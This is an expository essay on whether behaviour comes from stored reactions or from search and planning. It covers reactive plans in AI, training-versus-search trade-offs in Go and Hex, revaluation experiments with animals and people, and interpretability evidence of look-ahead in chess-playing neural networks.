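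The count treats a plan as an arbitrary function, in which knowing the right response to one situation does not help predict the right response to another. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, because even a small picture has a great many pixels. In real tasks, many situations call for the same response, and a circuit can exploit that.

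Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 362,880 possible situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks it can see. He ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly in all of them. Its central circuit has 152 gates. Blockhead keeps a few markers on the scene, including one on the block it has to copy next and another on top of whatever covers the block it needs. To reach that block, it moves everything above it onto the table without identifying the blocks it moves. It has no model of the world and doesn't compare plans.

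The 152 gates don't include Blockhead's visual system, which can find a block with any given letter on request. Chapman's version of that system also read the blocks' positions directly from the computer's memory rather than seeing them. So some of the work happens outside the circuit. But no table could hold 10^56 arrangements, and Blockhead works without comparing options. Like the remainder rule, it is a compact reactive procedure for a highly structured task.

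Schoppers (1989) defended his plans on similar grounds in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. He described the choice as "the classic time-space trade-off" and considered both extremes undesirable, but argued for using more space. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) calculated that his plans for stacking *N* blocks grow only as *N* cubed, although the number of arrangements grows roughly as *N* to the power *N*. The plans stay this small because their rules use variables. A rule such as "remove whatever is on top of the block you want" applies to every block, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each.

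Jonsson and Backstrom settled part of the dispute in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They call a universal plan small and fast if its size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and complete if it reaches the goal whenever the goal is reachable. They prove that some planning problems have no universal plan with all three properties, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which would refute a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of computational problems.

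The proof turns logical puzzles into planning problems. The agent sets each variable in the puzzle to true or false, and can then mark the conditions that its choices satisfy. It can mark them all only if the puzzle has a solution. A small, fast and complete plan would therefore solve every puzzle of a given size quickly, which the conjecture rules out. The planning problems are otherwise very simple, since no action undoes the effect of an earlier one.

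Complete universal plans are easy to construct if either speed or size doesn't matter. With unlimited storage, a designer can store the best action for every state in a huge decision tree. With unlimited time, the agent can run an ordinary planner, carry out the first step of the shortest plan and then plan again. (If the plan didn't have to be the shortest, the planner might always begin by flipping an irrelevant switch, and the agent would flip it back and forth forever.) The tree and the planner can compute the same policy, one by storage and the other by search. Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem shows that for some problems, any complete universal plan must be very large or very slow.

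By then the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggested. Ginsberg never objected to preparing for likely situations, and he accepted that stored reactions could be good enough for walking or playing a video game. When Nils Nilsson suggested that one of the stored actions could be "plan", Ginsberg replied that the table would then be only a compact way of storing plans the agent already had. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) separates pure reactive plans, which cover all situations, from caches, which cover some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Chapman thought that many tasks require people to make and use plans, though not in the way that the planning programs of the time did.

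Ginsberg also proposed that behaviour is cognitive if an agent can improve it by spending more mental effort. The remainder rule fails this test because extra time doesn't help. A search of limited depth passes if looking further ahead would sometimes produce a better move. Researchers have measured how much extra effort helps programs that play board games.

### Measurements in Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned to play Go entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. In 2017 its developers, David Silver and colleagues, reported an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network without the search. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win, and a difference of 2,130 points means that the network alone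 would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. Still, the network alone was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, that used search to beat a professional player in 2015.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. During training, a 64-node tree search improved on the network's choice of moves, and the network learned from the resulting games. Training thus gradually amortised the search by turning its results into stored judgement.

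Jones then let the trained networks play with trees of between one and 512 nodes. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play, with no loss of strength. This held down to a tree with a single node, which contains only the current position. At that rate, a player trained with about 34 times as much computation could be equally strong with one sixty-fourth as much during play.

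Jones was surprised that the rate was so favourable to training, because he had expected a program to need much less computation during play than in training for the same improvement. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the program's moves in every position it might meet. So whether it is better to add computation in training or during play depends partly on how many games the program will play.

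He also found that strength increased smoothly with computation. He had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had learned some key insight. Later work supports his finding. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a curve to Jones's results for one network and accurately extrapolates how its strength grows with the number of nodes in the tree. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work by Neumann and Gros, who found that strength grows similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. Their result extends Jones's findings on training to other games, but does not test his exchange rate between training and search.

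This is good evidence that stored judgement and search can replace each other gradually in at least one demanding game. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the player, because strength is a property of the policy. A network could get steadily stronger while its method changed abruptly, and a network that plays without a tree might still compare moves internally. Jones also allows that the smoothness may be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

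The results also make Ginsberg's criterion look less like a sharp boundary. As Jones gave each network a larger search tree, its strength rose and then levelled off. By Ginsberg's criterion, the program's play would be cognitive while more search could still improve it, and would stop being cognitive once it was perfect.

### What small steps can prove

The depth series is like the example of the man who goes bald one hair at a time. It could show that some procedures are borderline without showing that the lookup table and the full search are alike. That conclusion also requires the premise that a vague boundary never marks a real difference, which would rule out most of the distinctions people make.

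The series may have a sharp boundary, because the last comparison disappears at a definite step, as it did when a compiler turned the search into a table. If a reactive procedure is one that makes no comparisons, that step turns one kind into the other, and the argument's second premise is false. The premise is more plausible if the difference lies in how much of the player's success comes from comparing options during play, because that amount can shrink gradually, as it does when the list of estimates grows.

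Mixing two things doesn't make them the same. A hybrid car can use petrol and electricity in any proportion, and it still has two motors. When a chess engine uses an endgame table, a programmer can tell which evaluations came from the table and which from the search, much as Harwood could point to the rows of a lookup table inside a larger program. Jones could measure an exchange rate only because he could change the size of the tree without changing the network. The parts may be much harder to separate in a network that does everything in one pass, but that doesn't show they are absent.

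The resources each procedure needs also matter. In the counter game, every procedure in the series is practical to build. In chess, an endgame table for eight pieces would take roughly two petabytes if storage kept growing at the same rate, and nobody could ever build one for all 32. The series from full search to complete table is therefore possible in theory, but a physical chess player could use only some of the procedures in it. Because the storage needed grows exponentially, a small increase in the variety of situations can make a large table impossible to store. An agent in a varied world must then calculate many of its answers, though Blockhead shows that it need not do so by comparing options.

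### More than one scale

The argument also assumes that the procedures lie along a single line, with reactions at one end and search at the other. At least four things can vary, and the players of the counter game combine them in different ways:

| Procedure | Computation for a pile of 21 | Alternatives compared | Replaceable goal | Piles covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One reading | None | No | 21 |
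| Remainder rule | One division | None | No | All |
| Formula with *g* | One subtraction, one division | None | Yes, two goals | All |
| Stored scores | Three readings | Three moves | No | 21 |
| Unrolled search | 21 units | Up to three moves at each pile | Yes, two goals | 21 |
| Full search | 223,317 lines of play | Every line | Yes, any scoring of a finished game | All, given time |

The remainder rule and the agent with stored scores each resemble the full search in a different way. The rule works for a pile of any size, as the search does, but considers no alternatives. The agent considers alternatives but does not work for piles larger than 21. Ranking the two on a single scale of closeness to the search would require deciding how many new situations count as much as one comparison, and the procedures give no basis for deciding that.

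Computation per decision can also vary independently. A player who can't divide could find the remainder by repeatedly subtracting four. With 4,001 counters, this takes a thousand subtractions, but the player never considers an alternative move. The time taken would wrongly suggest that the player was thinking hard about the options.

The dispute over universal plans involved several of these differences at once. Schoppers and Ginsberg mostly argued about storage and time, but a universal plan also serves only one goal. The planner in Jonsson and Backstrom's proof takes the goal as an input, so one program of fixed size serves every goal. A universal plan and the planner can produce the same moves for a single goal, but if the goal changes, the universal plan has to be replaced, while the planner can be run again with the new goal.

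These features do tend to occur together. An agent with many goals, many situations and little storage has to calculate its actions, and for many tasks the only known way to do that is to compare alternatives. This may be why psychologists often find it natural to place habit and planning at two ends of one scale. But the pattern comes from the tasks' demands and the storage limits, so it may differ for an agent with other tasks or much more storage.

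Computation and range vary only by amount, so neither offers an obvious place for a sharp line. Comparing alternatives and having an input for the goal are better candidates because a procedure either has each feature or lacks it, even if outdated estimates can limit how well it pursues a new goal. However, the two features would put the line in different places. The formula with *g* accepts a new goal but compares nothing, while the agent with stored scores compares its moves by a standard that nobody can change without replacing the scores.

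## Habit and planning in animals and people

A programmer can read a chess engine's code to see whether it compares moves, but nobody can inspect a wasp or a person that way. Biologists and psychologists instead look for situations in which a stored reaction and a plan would lead to different behaviour. These are hard to find because a rich enough reaction and a sensible plan can look the same.

### The wasp and the cricket

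The stock example of a fixed routine is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. In the version philosophers know, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check the burrow again. The experimenter repeats this forty times, and the wasp never pulls the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this sort of mindless competence, and Daniel Dennett used the story in his books for thirty years.

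In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source. Dennett took it from a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, and Hofstadter took it from a 1968 book in which Wooldridge repeated the passage nearly unchanged. The references in the 1963 book include a popular biology book from 1931 that tells the story in nearly the same words. The same paragraph of the 1931 book adds that two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, repeated the experiment and found that their wasp eventually dragged the prey straight in. Wooldridge left this out. He also left out the name of Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who reported the original experiment in 1879, and so made the story hard to check.

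Fabre's own results were mixed. Wasps at the first and third sites he tested never varied their routine, but those at the second began taking the prey straight in after two or three attempts. The Peckhams' wasp took the prey straight in on the fifth occasion one day, after four removals the next, and after seven on the last. Jane Brockmann ran a much more systematic test in 1985, moving the prey of 31 wasps to 15 positions in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten pulled the prey in before the end, five stopped looking for it, and four dropped out for other reasons.

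The test is also weaker than either side assumed. A wasp that stops after four rounds may not have worked anything out, because a reaction that fades with repetition would also stop. There may also be a reason for a wasp to carry on. Walter Teschner noticed in the 1950s that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so they would have to learn a new movement to skip it. Brockmann thought that going in again helps keep the prey from getting stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards.

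In a Dutch study from 1941, Gerard Baerends gave digger wasps of a related genus plaster nests so that he could add or remove caterpillars. He found that a wasp looking after several nests inspects each one without bringing prey, and that the nest's state at that inspection determines how much food the wasp brings to it for the rest of the day and even the next day. Yet when Baerends moved a caterpillar belonging to a wasp of the same species, the wasp repeated its routine up to twenty times. An insect can therefore be rigid in one task and flexible in another, which makes it hard to place the whole animal on a scale from reacting to planning.

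### Spiders that take detours

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by a roundabout route. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a spider stands on a tower and sees two boxes, one holding lures made from dead prey and the other holding pieces of leaf. A separate walkway leads to each box, and the apparatus is surrounded by water, which these spiders dislike. To reach the lures, the spider has to climb down, walk directly away from them and find the start of the right walkway. The experimenters removed all the lures once the spider had left the top of the tower. Even so, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and only 15 chose the wrong one. Each spider had a single trial and had never seen the apparatus before. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that all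 fifteen species in the experiment chose correctly more often than chance.

A second experiment had only one walkway, but sometimes also a causeway straight to the prey. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, found that 49 of 60 spiders took the causeway when it was there, and 38 of 60 went to the walkway when it wasn't. The other 22 headed for the edge where the causeway would have started. When the box held leaves, none of the 49 spiders they tested chose the walkway. So the route depended both on what was in the box and on whether there was a causeway to it.

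The spiders chose a path with no prey in view and without having practised the route, so they must have retained some information from the tower. Cross and colleagues think it was a plan, formed in advance from an internal representation of the problem. But the spiders might have retained much less than that, perhaps only a direction to walk in. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, review the dispute over whether animals in such tasks represent the goal at all. They describe robots given a task that chicks had already solved, in which the subject sees a goal behind a barrier and has to turn away from it and enter one of four compartments. Only two of the compartments lead to the goal, but 22 of 24 robots chose one of them, with no map and no stored position of the goal. Success alone is therefore not evidence of a map, though chicks may still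 use one.

Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, recorded where the spiders looked before setting off. When one of two routes had a gap in it, the spiders inspected both and then chose the complete one. Their gaze seemed to follow two simple rules. It moved along the horizontal parts of a route away from the lure, and when such a part ended, it turned back towards the lure. Scanning this way gradually brought their gaze to the complete route, and the spiders usually set off for the route they had looked at most.

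If *Portia* chooses this way, it considers more than one route before moving and rejects one that won't work, which is close to run-time search. But it does this by looking along real walkways, so it never has to predict anything it can't see. The experiments are good evidence that a very small brain can select a route in advance and remember the choice, but much weaker evidence of a world model. The evidence for a world model would be stronger if the spider had to plan a route whose parts it had seen only at different times.

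### Changing the worth of a reward

Rats can be tested on facts they learned at different times. A *revaluation test* changes the worth of an outcome, or what leads to it, and checks whether behaviour adjusts without new practice. The changed rule in the counter game, where taking the last counter loses, was a test of this kind. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), gave the classic version to hungry rats:

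1. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters then made one of the foods unpleasant by pairing it with an injection that caused illness. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food.
3. The rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

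Rats pressed the lever less when they had learned to dislike the food it had produced than when they had learned to dislike the free food. Illness in general can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have discovered during the test that the lever now produced bad food, because it produced no food at all. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is bad. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, they would have kept pressing.

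Adams reported in 1982 that this sensitivity can disappear with practice. After earning food with 100 presses, rats pressed less when the food lost its value, but after 500 they did not. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams also found in 1983 that rats kept their sensitivity better if pressing faster earned more food than if food became available only after unpredictable intervals, when extra presses gained them little.

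*Hierarchical Action Control* sets out the usual explanation. An action such as pressing a lever is at first *goal-directed*, meaning that it depends on a learned link between the action and its outcome. Practice strengthens a second link, directly from the situation to the response, until this habit controls the action. On this account the two processes compete, and the overtrained rat has switched from goal-directed control to habit.

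However, some later experiments make the effect of overtraining harder to interpret. Experimenters trained rats while they were hungry and tested them when they were not. Rats pressed less in the test if they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach and learned that they were less attractive then. This effect also disappeared after overtraining, but the overtrained rats had eaten many more pellets while hungry, and the effect returned when the experimenters gave them more experience of eating pellets on a full stomach. So a rat can fail a revaluation test because it has not properly learned the new value, even if its behaviour still depends on the outcome.

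Passing the test doesn't prove that the rat compares options either. It might follow a single chain from lever to food to disgust and hold back without considering an alternative. Brain recordings offer more direct evidence of comparison. At a fork in a maze, rats sometimes stop and look back and forth before they choose. Kabadayi and colleagues report that during these pauses, cells in the hippocampus that normally signal the rat's location signal future outcomes instead, as if the rat were trying out the alternatives. The pauses are most common when the problem is new and disappear after repeated trials, which fits the idea that practice replaces run-time search with a process that needs less computation.

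### The two-step task

Making an animal ill works only once, and researchers wanted a test they could repeat hundreds of times with people. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed one, the *two-step task*, in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011). On each trial, the participant first chooses between two options, called left and right here. Left leads to a green screen 70 per cent of the time and a yellow screen the other 30 per cent, and right does the reverse. On that screen, the participant makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

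The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses left, lands unexpectedly on yellow, and wins. A habit learner, which repeats whatever was followed by reward, becomes more likely to choose left again. A planner reasons that yellow is now more promising and that right is the usual way to get there. If the planner had rated both screens at 0.5 and now rates yellow at 0.6, then

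`left: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53`

`right: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57`

so it switches. A loss after a rare transition has the opposite effect:

| Last trial | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, loss | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, loss | Switches | Repeats |

Researchers call the habit learner *model-free* and the planner *model-based*. Daw and colleagues' participants behaved partly like each. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if the win had followed a rare transition. Many researchers took this as a sign that two systems contribute to each choice, and used the balance between them to measure how much a person plans.

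The measure has several weaknesses. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows by simulation that planners win no more money in this task than habit learners. One reason is that the rare transitions remove more than half of the advantage of aiming for the better screen. If the best option on one screen wins 75 per cent of the time and the best on the other wins 50 per cent, always aiming for the better screen wins 67.5 per cent of trials, and always aiming for the worse one wins 57.5 per cent. Someone who could plan might therefore decide that it wasn't worth the effort.

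Planning in this task doesn't have to be slow and effortful, either. Earlier experiments had shown that people plan less when they have to do something else at the same time. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, found that a second task no longer interfered once people had practised the planning task. Their choices became automatic but still showed the pattern of a planner, even though practice is supposed to turn plans into habits. Either they had learned to plan with little effort, or they had found a reactive procedure that produces the same choices.

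### A reaction that passes for a plan

Such a procedure exists. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can "masquerade" as model-based ones. The simple habit learner in the two-step task treats the start of every trial as the same situation. But suppose a learner's description of its situation includes where the last trial ended and whether it won. It then faces four situations, and can learn by ordinary reward which option does best in each:

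| Where the last trial ended | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Left | Right |
| Yellow | Right | Left |

This is a lookup table with four entries. For example, after choosing left, landing on yellow and winning, the learner chooses right. In all four cases it repeats or switches just as the planner above does, but it never predicts which screen will follow a choice. So this pattern of choices alone can't show that a person or an animal is planning. This matters particularly for animals, which may need thousands of trials to learn the task and so have time to acquire such a table.

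One remedy is to change where each choice leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task for mice in which the common and rare transitions sometimes swap. If left now usually leads to yellow, all four entries in the table are wrong and the learner has to relearn each one. A planner that notices the reversal only has to update its belief about where left and right lead. The experimenters also recorded from and temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. Activity there reflected which state the mouse's choice was likely to lead to. Silencing it disrupted the influence of the transitions on later choices, but the mice still learned from reward in the simpler way.

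Planning can also be mistaken for habit. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) propose that habits are packaged sequences of actions, and that a goal-directed process chooses among them as it would among single actions. Someone who has just won might repeat the whole sequence "left, then the upper picture", even after a rare transition. Their first choice would then look model-free, although they had chosen the sequence for its expected outcome. If the proposal is right, a person carrying out a sequence should make the second choice quickly, and make the same one even if the wrong screen comes up. Dezfouli and Balleine found evidence of this in people's choices and reaction times.

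*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* presents experiments designed to separate the two explanations, and the results suggest that both apply to people. There may then be at least two kinds of habit, one that stores how well an action has turned out and one that stores which action comes next. A person could also seem to act from habit while planning with a mistaken model. Someone who thought that left had just become the usual way to yellow would have a good reason to choose left again after winning at yellow, but an observer who assumed they had the correct model would count this as habit.

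### Storing the future

Both Akam's table and the simple habit learner store actions or their values. A learner could instead store its expectations about where it will end up, and work out their value when it has to choose. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, the *Predictive representations* paper, the formula for this *successor representation* amounts to

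`V(s) = sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)`

Here *V(s)* is the value of being in state *s*, *R(s′)* is the reward now available in state *s′*, and *M(s, s′)* is the time the learner expects to spend in *s′* after starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less. The learner learns *M* from experience by correcting its expectations a little after each move. It can use the same kind of learning rule that a habit learner uses for rewards.

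When the rewards change, the learner can get the right values at once by multiplying its stored expectations by the new rewards, without imagining any sequence of events. When the transitions change, its expectations are out of date. People who rely on this representation should therefore adapt better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, and Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested this in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

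*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* gives the design of such an experiment. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, which can be numbered:

`1 → 3 → 5, worth 10`

`2 → 4 → 6, worth 1`

They then see new sequences that start only from pictures 3 and 4. In *reward revaluation*, picture 3 still leads to 5 and picture 4 to 6, but the rewards are swapped. In *transition revaluation*, 5 is still worth 10 and 6 is still worth 1, but 3 now leads to 6 and 4 to 5. Finally, the participants choose between starting from 1 or 2, and the right answer is now 2 in both conditions.

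A habit learner chooses picture 1 in both conditions, because it has a stored value of 10 for that picture and has had no reason to revise it. A planner with an up-to-date model chooses picture 2 in both. A learner with a successor representation chooses correctly in the first condition, because it expects to reach picture 5 from picture 1 and knows that picture 5 is now worth only 1. But it chooses wrongly in the second, because it has not started from picture 1 again and still expects to end up at picture 5.

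Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted to changed rewards better than to changed transitions. Neither a pure habit learner nor a pure planner would show this difference. But people did adjust somewhat to changed transitions, so a successor representation can't be the whole explanation. People may combine it with some planning, or update their stored expectations in quiet moments. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes Momennejad and colleagues' description of the result as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

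The stored expectations also depend on the learner's past behavior. A rat that always turned left at a junction will expect to spend hardly any time in the right-hand arm, and if somebody moves the food to that arm, the rat's representation will undervalue every path that leads to the junction. The 2026 paper *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies this idea to *latent learning*, in which animals explore a maze without reward and later learn faster where the food is. The benefit depends on how they moved while exploring. A successor representation can explain this because it records the consequences of the learner's own habits, whereas a perfect map would be the same however the animal had acquired it.

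The successor representation is hard to classify by the definitions of a cognitive engine because it predicts the future and accepts new goals, but its predictions are stored averages. In Millidge's terms, the learner amortises its forecasts and computes their value when it chooses. It can learn those forecasts with a habit learner's rule, so knowing how an animal learns isn't enough to predict whether it will behave flexibly.

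### Planning up to a point

People might also plan a few steps ahead and then rely on habit, as a chess program searches to a limited depth and then trusts a stored estimate. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Integration of Habits into Depth-Limited Planning Defines a Habitual-Goal-Directed Spectrum* (2016). They extended the two-step task to three steps, so that a participant could plan all the way to the reward, plan only part of the way, or not plan at all. If a person looks *d* steps ahead, the value of an option is

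`rewards predicted over the next d steps + stored value of the state reached`

This is pure habit when *d* is zero and pure planning when *d* is as long as the task. Participants' choices fitted a mixture of this kind, which Keramati and colleagues call "plan-until-habit", and they planned less far ahead when they had less time to decide. This is the best evidence that people's choices can fall between habit and planning. People also have a reason to change how far ahead they plan, since looking further ahead takes longer but gives a more accurate answer.

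In 2025, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* applied a similar measure to people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row, these patients looked less far ahead than other people and overlooked more features of the position. The same study used a version of the two-step task in which the common transitions occurred 75 per cent of the time, and found little sign of planning in any group, including healthy people. The two-step task therefore failed to detect an ability that the same groups showed to different degrees in a more complex game.

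A scale of depth would settle the matter if every intermediate learner belonged on it, but a learner with a successor representation does not. Consider someone who looks one step ahead and then uses a stored value. When the sequences that start from pictures 3 and 4 change, in either rewards or transitions, this person learns new values for 3 and 4. Asked about picture 1, they predict 3, look up its new value and answer correctly. Now suppose that the rewards swap again, but participants see only pictures 5 and 6 with their new rewards. The stored value of 3 is then out of date, so the person who looks one step ahead makes a mistake. The learner with a successor representation answers correctly because it predicts 5 directly from 1.

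| What changes, and where it is experienced | Stored values | Successor representation | One step ahead, then stored values | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, starting from 3 and 4 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Transitions, starting from 3 and 4 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Rewards, at 5 and 6 only | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

The two intermediate learners are both more flexible than a purely habitual learner and less flexible than a full planner. But each passes a test that the other fails, so they cannot be ranked against each other on a single scale from habit to planning.

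### Two systems, one scale or several dimensions

The case for two systems rests mainly on results that separate one kind of learning from another. Overtraining can remove a rat's sensitivity to the value of food while leaving the action intact, and silencing part of a mouse's brain can disrupt what it learns from transitions but not what it learns from reward. A single mechanism that did more or less of the same thing would not easily produce such selective effects. But these effects show only that some components are separable, and a single system can have separable components, just as a radio has a tuner and an amplifier that can fail independently.

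In *Beyond Dichotomies in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argue against dividing learning into "model-free" and "model-based". These labels describe two families of algorithms, but researchers often treat them as the names of two processes in the brain and identify these with habit and deliberation, or with fast and slow thinking. Collins and Cockburn point out that these pairs need not match, and that both kinds of algorithm depend on other abilities, such as working out which features of a situation matter. The imitation that Akam and colleagues describe is an example, since the reactive learner's apparent foresight comes entirely from its description of the situation. The people who learned to do the two-step task automatically are another, because their choices were both model-based and effortless.

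A defender of two systems can reply that having both may be efficient. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) develops a model in which an agent does well while keeping the description length of its behaviour short. The agent ends up with a simple process that handles most situations and a more complicated one that takes over where it improves performance enough to justify the longer description. Its behaviour then looks like the work of two systems, both in the two-step task and in other experiments. This explains why habit and planning so often appear together, but the division comes from a tradeoff that could change with the task, and the model doesn't require the division to be the same in every animal.

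Several dimensions describe these results better than two systems or a single scale do. Keramati's participants differed in how far they looked ahead, while Momennejad's differed, in effect, in which facts they had stored in advance. Akam's reactive learners differ from simple ones in how they describe their situation. Some of these differences are gradual, such as planning depth under time pressure. Others are not, because a learner either uses a prediction of the next state or doesn't. The reversals in the mouse experiment were an attempt to find out whether the mice used one. Passing one revaluation test shows that an animal can use one kind of new information without practice, but further tests can reveal limits that the first one missed.

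## Search inside and around neural networks

Researchers can read every internal value in a neural network and change any of them while the network is running, which nobody can do with a wasp. A network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that usually stay fixed afterwards. Often nobody has written a search into the program that uses the weights, but the network might still search. The unrolled circuit for the counter game judges every pile in a single pass, so a fixed network can contain a search. Whether training ever produces one is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from chess.

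### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to copy the judgements of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. The largest network they trained to predict these estimates had 270 million weights. The search is amortised because Stockfish did it in advance. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the best predicted result.

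The player solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions had appeared in training. In fast games against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify that label. The same player was rated only 2299 against other programs, online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

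Ruoss and colleagues argue that the player can't have memorised its moves, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. That rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the player searches. The remainder rule also handles piles that nobody has stored, without searching, and a large network might contain thousands of rules of thumb that together cover most of chess.

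### Looking ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of the network in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a network with a tree search. The paper studies only the part of the network that proposes moves. This part has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change what the network has computed about one square and leave the rest alone.

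The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because rules of thumb were less likely to be enough to solve these. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to capture it, and on the third move White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

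Jenner and colleagues measured such effects in log odds:

`log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )`

where *p* is the probability Leela gives to the correct first move. They changed each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, ran Leela on the changed position, and copied its activations for a single square into a run on the original. When they did this in layer 10 for the square where the third move ends, the log odds fell by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the remaining squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would take 50 per cent to 37.

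One component in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the component's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. Leela also has components whose links follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move was a rook move, the experimenters blocked the information that the rook components carried away from the rook's destination, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. This result suggests that Leela computes what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

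They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to identify the square where the third move would end. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The probe alone shows only that the information is present. The interventions show that Leela uses it, which the theorems about world models cannot establish from behaviour.

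However, Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. A network could examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails, which would be look-ahead without search. They also chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so we can't tell from their results how often Leela relies on it in ordinary positions.

### Whether Leela compares moves

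Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the look-ahead further, to the fifth move and faintly to the seventh. He also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gives two first moves a probability of about one half each, and the two moves lead to different follow-ups. When he disrupted the activations for the third move of one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. The later consequences of both lines therefore seem to affect the choice.

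A comparison would produce this result, but a very simple one would be enough. Leela's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Leela might score each move separately and compare the scores only at the end, like the agent with stored scores in the counter game. Unlike that agent's scores, some of Leela's depend on moves that haven't happened yet.

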